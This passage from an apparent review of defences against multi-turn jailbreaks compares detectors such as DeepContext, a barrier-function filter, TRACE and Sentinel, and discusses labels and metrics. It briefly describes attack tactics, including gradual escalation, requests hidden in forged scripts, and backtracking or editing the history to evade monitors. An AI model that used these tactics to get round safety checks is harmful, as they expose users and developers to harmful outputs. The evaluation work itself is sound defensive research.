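| Neural barrier function | Embeddings of the user's messages (the model's replies serve only in training) | A learned state of the dialogue |

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) encodes each user message with a small language model and passes the result to a recurrent network, which updates a stored state at every turn. A classifier uses both the state and the latest message, so it can flag either a slow escalation or a blunt request. On 210 attacks and 800 benign conversations, *DeepContext* caught 83% of the attacks, and 86% of its alarms were correct, which implies false alarms on about 3.5% of the benign conversations. Its F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best of the nine other detectors.

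Conversation length may have helped here too, since the attacks had a median of seven turns and the benign conversations four. Albrethsen and colleagues report no results for conversations of equal length. They also trained their system on other samples from three of the collections in the test, an advantage the off-the-shelf detectors probably lacked. The system never processes the model's replies, so it can't detect harm that appears only in them.

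Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, borrow from control engineering, where a barrier function marks the states that a machine must not enter. They learn a state x_k that changes with each user message, and they train it to predict the model's reply. Before the model receives message u_k, a second network computes

h(x_(k−1), u_k) = P(unsafe) − max P(safe grade)

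The probabilities are for the grades that a language model acting as judge would give the next exchange, and several of those grades can be safe. The filter blocks the message when h exceeds a threshold. A threshold of zero can make the filter strict. For example, if the unsafe grade has a probability of 0.3 and four safe grades have 0.175 each, h is positive and the filter blocks the message, even though the exchange has a 0.7 probability of being safe.

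Hu and colleagues prove that the conversation stays safe if h stays below the threshold for every message a user might reasonably send next. They can't check every such message, so in training they assume that their attack data contains the worst possible ones. The guarantee depends on this assumption and on how well the learned state predicts the real model's behaviour. They report that their method balances safety and helpfulness better than safety training, prompt-based defences and small guard models.

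Text-based detectors can also move between models without retraining. *TRACE* reports that Hu and colleagues trained their released filter on attacks against GPT-3.5-turbo, and it runs that filter unchanged in front of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Kulkarni's detectors need labelled activations from each model they monitor.

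## Labelling the harmful turn and testing detectors fairly

The published error rates of *DeepContext*, Kulkarni's detectors and the probes of Kramár and colleagues can't show which detector is best, because each study used different language models, attacks and benign conversations. The studies also define "attack" differently, since Kulkarni's labels for real chats come from a tool that rates each message on its own.

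Changing only the attack can reverse the ranking of defences. *TRACE* compares several defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same 120 harmful goals throughout. The table gives the percentage of goals for which at least one attack attempt succeeded. In this test, Llama Guard 3 receives the whole conversation after each reply.

| Defence | X-Teaming | Crescendo | ActorAttack | Foot-in-the-Door | ICON |
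|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 74.2 | 45.0 | 80.8 | 86.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.2 | 49.1 | 20.8 | 25.8 | 70.0 |
| Hu and colleagues' filter | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.5 | 74.2 | 7.5 |

Foot-in-the-Door raises its demands in small steps, and ICON hides the request in a forged document such as a film script. Llama Guard would finish 48 points ahead of the filter in a test with only Foot-in-the-Door, but 62 points behind it in a test with only ICON. The two defences also block different numbers of harmless prompts, so even the results on a single attack don't compare them at equal false-alarm rates.

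### When an escalating conversation becomes harmful

A label can mark the turn at which the user's intent becomes apparent, the turn at which a request needs a harmful answer, or the turn at which the model gives that answer. The five-level scale in *TRACE* separates intent from request:

| Level | Conversation up to the latest message | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign | Answer fully |
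| 2 | Sensitive but benign | Answer fully |
| 3 | Heading in a harmful direction | Give limited help |
| 4 | Disguised request that demands harmful content | Decline |
| 5 | Openly harmful | Decline |

A conversation reaches level 3 when its turns together reveal a harmful direction that no single turn would suggest. It reaches level 4 when a natural, helpful answer to the latest message would require harmful content.

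In the schematic attack, the questions about a period of history and about improvisation are level 1. The question about one dangerous item is level 2 or 3, because a history student might also ask it. "How did they do that?" is level 4 if a natural answer would contain usable instructions, but level 3 if a few general sentences would be enough. The labels for a two-class probe could therefore be 0, 0, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0, 1, depending on the cutoff and how much detail a helpful answer needs.

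Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the levels in the training data. To check them, two graduate students independently rated 200 conversation prefixes. Their quadratic-weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.90 with each other and 0.84 to 0.86 with Claude. But this measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so differences of one level lower it only slightly, even though they can change which turn is labelled as the start of the harm. For example, if levels 1 to 5 made up 45%, 7.5%, 20%, 20% and 7.5% of the sample, two raters could disagree by one level on 40% of the prefixes, agree on the rest, and still reach 0.90.

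The defence is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that writes an assessment of the conversation before each answer. Across seven attack frameworks, attackers succeeded on an average of 14.5% of goals against it, compared with 74.9% against the original model and 31.4% against the best other defence. On attack conversations, it chose to answer fully at 97% of first turns and to decline at 76% of seventh turns. This supports labelling each turn separately, as Kulkarni's results also suggest.

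### Labels from replaying the conversation

Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, define the important turns by their effect. They replace one user turn with a neutral message, keep the other user turns fixed, and have the model answer again. The turn counts as strong evidence if the score for unsafe behavior falls by at least 0.40, and as weak evidence if it falls by between 0.25 and 0.40.

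In the schematic attack, replacing the fourth message would remove the instructions. Replacing the third would too, because "that" in the fourth message would no longer refer to the dangerous item. Replay would therefore mark turn 3 as evidence even if its question was harmless when the user asked it. A monitor at turn 3 can't see the fourth message, so training it on these labels would teach it to flag people asking harmless history questions. The labels are better suited to auditing finished conversations, which is how Subramanian and colleagues mainly use them. They can also miss evidence, since replacing only one of two turns that mention the item might not change the response.

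MTAG-Probe is a text classifier trained to find these turns. Its F1 score for choosing the right turns was 63.6%, compared with 39.5% for a language model acting as a safety judge and 35.6% for the model that had given the unsafe answers. Paraphrasing the user's messages lowered the classifier's score from 61.9% to 46.9% on the full test set, so it depends partly on wording. As a detector of whole conversations, it caught 78.6% of attacks and flagged 5.5% of benign conversations.

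Some of those attacks may not have been harmful. Two annotators, who did not see the dataset's labels, read all 182 unsafe test conversations. Both judged the outcome at least partially unsafe in 84.2% of the conversations with strong replay evidence, but in only 41.9% of those that language models alone had confirmed. Overall, both confirmed 117 of the 182. A detector that does not flag one of the other 65 is counted as missing an attack, even though at least one annotator thought the conversation was safe or unclear.

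Automatic judges disagree even more. Subramanian and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma on 8,057 conversations that count as positive in Husieva and Alvarez's data. Llama Guard classed 926 as unsafe and ShieldGemma 1,029, but only 255 were in both groups. The low totals may be partly correct, because Husieva and Alvarez sort conversations by the attacker's goal and many attacks fail, but that doesn't explain the small overlap.

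### Human attacks, automated attacks and missing turns

Li and colleagues' 2024 collection is a useful test because people wrote the attacks, but many of its conversations use direct requests, which makes it easier. On Llama, the GradSafe detector did much better on this collection than on successful Crescendo attacks, so a good result on human-written attacks may be weak evidence of how well a detector handles attacks that avoid open requests.

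Each automated attack framework has its own style. In the data for *TRACE*, most Crescendo conversations use research as a pretext, and ActorAttack follows a five-question plan. A detector trained on Crescendo might learn to flag academic language. Holding out a whole framework from training tests for this, as does adding benign conversations with real students and researchers.

The logs can also leave out messages that a deployed detector would score. When the model refuses, Crescendo can withdraw the message and try another, ActorAttack rewrites the question, and Chain-of-Attacks can return to an earlier point in the conversation. Foot-in-the-Door can send up to 35 queries to complete eight planned turns. A log that keeps only the successful path omits the refused messages, even though the model processed them.

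In *PsychoPass*, an attacker could backtrack twice, and successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average. An attacker who backtracked twice in an attack of that length would have withdrawn more than a third of their messages. The withdrawn messages are probably the most openly harmful, so a test on a log that omits them may underestimate how many attacks a detector would catch. But the detector would benefit from them in deployment only if the developer kept their scores. Otherwise, an attacker could erase a high score from the running maximum by resubmitting an edited history. A fair test would replay all queries in the order the attacker sent them.

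### Ordinary chats and hard negatives

Testing on ordinary chats shows how many false alarms a detector would cause in normal use, and testing on hard negatives shows whether it responds to more than the subject. A comparison should report the two false-alarm rates separately, because a combined rate depends on the proportions of the mixture. If a detector flags 0.5% of ordinary chats and 10% of hard negatives, its combined rate is 5.25% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but about 0.6% if hard negatives are 1% of benign traffic.

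Subramanian and colleagues paired each adaptive attack with a benign conversation that has the same scenario and opening but moves towards a safe goal. They also built 587 hard negatives with no matching attack. The trained classifier, MTAG-Probe, marked evidence of harm in 42.2% of these, compared with 26.6% of the conversations without evidence in the main test. A simple keyword method did slightly better, marking evidence in 37.1% of the hard negatives. These rates cover only the marking of evidence, which is separate from the classifier's decision about the whole conversation.

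*TRACE* takes harmless prompts that sound harmful and adds up to three earlier turns that escalate towards each one. It uses these conversations in training, but tests for excessive refusals on single prompts. The trained model fully answered 93.3% of those single prompts, which doesn't show how often it would refuse a benign conversation that builds up gradually.

### Counting misses and measuring delay

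The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a detector has a 20% chance of missing each attack, independently of the others, and an attacker makes three attempts at the same goal. The chance that at least one attempt gets past the detector is 49%, but the chance that all three do is only 0.8%. The first figure matters to a developer who wants to block every harmful answer, and the second to one who bans an account after a single alarm.

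For a comparison between detectors, these measures cover the main differences:

| Measure | Definition | Details to report |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate per conversation | Share of benign conversations with at least one alarm | Number of turns; ordinary chats or hard negatives |
| Missed-attack rate | Share of successful attacks with no alarm | Attack framework; whether the log includes withdrawn messages |
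| Detection delay | Turn of the first alarm minus turn of the first harmful reply | Whether the detector reads the message or the finished reply |
| Timely detection rate | Share of successful attacks with an alarm before the model completes its first harmful reply | The judge that decides which reply is harmful |

The developer should first set every detector to the same false-alarm rate on benign conversations of the same length, since false alarms accumulate over turns. At a delay of zero, a probe on the user's message can still stop the reply, but a classifier that needs the finished reply is too late. Timely detection also counts missed attacks as failures, whereas the average delay leaves them out.

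The choice of judge can change which turn is labelled as the first harmful reply, or whether any is. When Subramanian and colleagues had models regenerate the replies in their 182 unsafe test conversations, one set of judges classed 99 final replies as unsafe and another judge classed 51 as unsafe.

### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Suppose that a test has ten attacks and ten benign conversations, each six turns long, and that the model gives its first harmful answer at turn 4 of every attack. Two invented probes read the user's messages in context. On eight of the attacks they give these scores:

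| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Detector B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Neither detector scores above 0.2 on the other two attacks. With both detectors, the highest score is 0.3 in nine of the benign conversations and 0.6 in one. Both have an AUROC of 0.80 when each conversation is represented by its highest score. At a threshold of 0.7, both catch eight attacks and raise no false alarms.

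Detector A raises its alarms at the fourth message, before the model answers. Detector B raises them at the sixth, two turns after the user received the harmful answer, so its timely detection rate is zero. B would need a threshold below 0.3 to raise an alarm by turn 4, and that threshold would flag all ten benign conversations. If every benign conversation reaches its highest score by turn 4, the AUROC on the first four turns is 0.80 for A and 0.36 for B.

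A probe could behave like B because the harmful reply is in the context from turn 5 onwards and may be easier to detect than a mild request for it. A late alarm can still end the conversation or prompt a review of the account, but it can't stop the first harmful answer.

### The multi-turn result for Sentinel

A single accuracy figure can reveal only a little about a detector. One example is Sentinel, presented at USENIX Security 2026, a small neural network that reads the activation at the last token from five to eight layers of the language model. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, by Liu, He and colleagues, reports that Sentinel reached 97.0% accuracy on a multi-turn test without further training.

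The training data contained no conversations. The harmful half was 1,000 text prompts derived from sexually explicit images, and the benign half was 1,000 short sentences about happy home life. The multi-turn test combined attacks from one public collection with ordinary dialogues from another, ChatAlpaca. Liu and colleagues don't state whether Sentinel received whole conversations or only the last messages, which language model it monitored, how many conversations the test included, or how many it wrongly flagged.

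The missing class sizes matter because a detector can score high accuracy by flagging nearly everything if most of the texts are harmful. On Labelled, one of their single-text test sets, Sentinel's accuracy was 83.7% to 84.5% across six language models. The reported precision and recall imply that about 84% of the texts were harmful, so flagging everything would have been about as accurate. They also imply that Sentinel flagged between 91% and nearly 100% of the harmless texts. With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, it caught only 5% to 26% of the harmful ones.

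A detector that flagged everything would also reach 97.0% accuracy on the multi-turn conversations if 97% of them were attacks. The result would be much stronger with equal numbers of attacks and benign dialogues, though Sentinel might still be separating the two collections by their style. Liu and colleagues conclude that safety-relevant signals persist across turns, but accuracy without the class sizes or the false-alarm rate is weak evidence for that.
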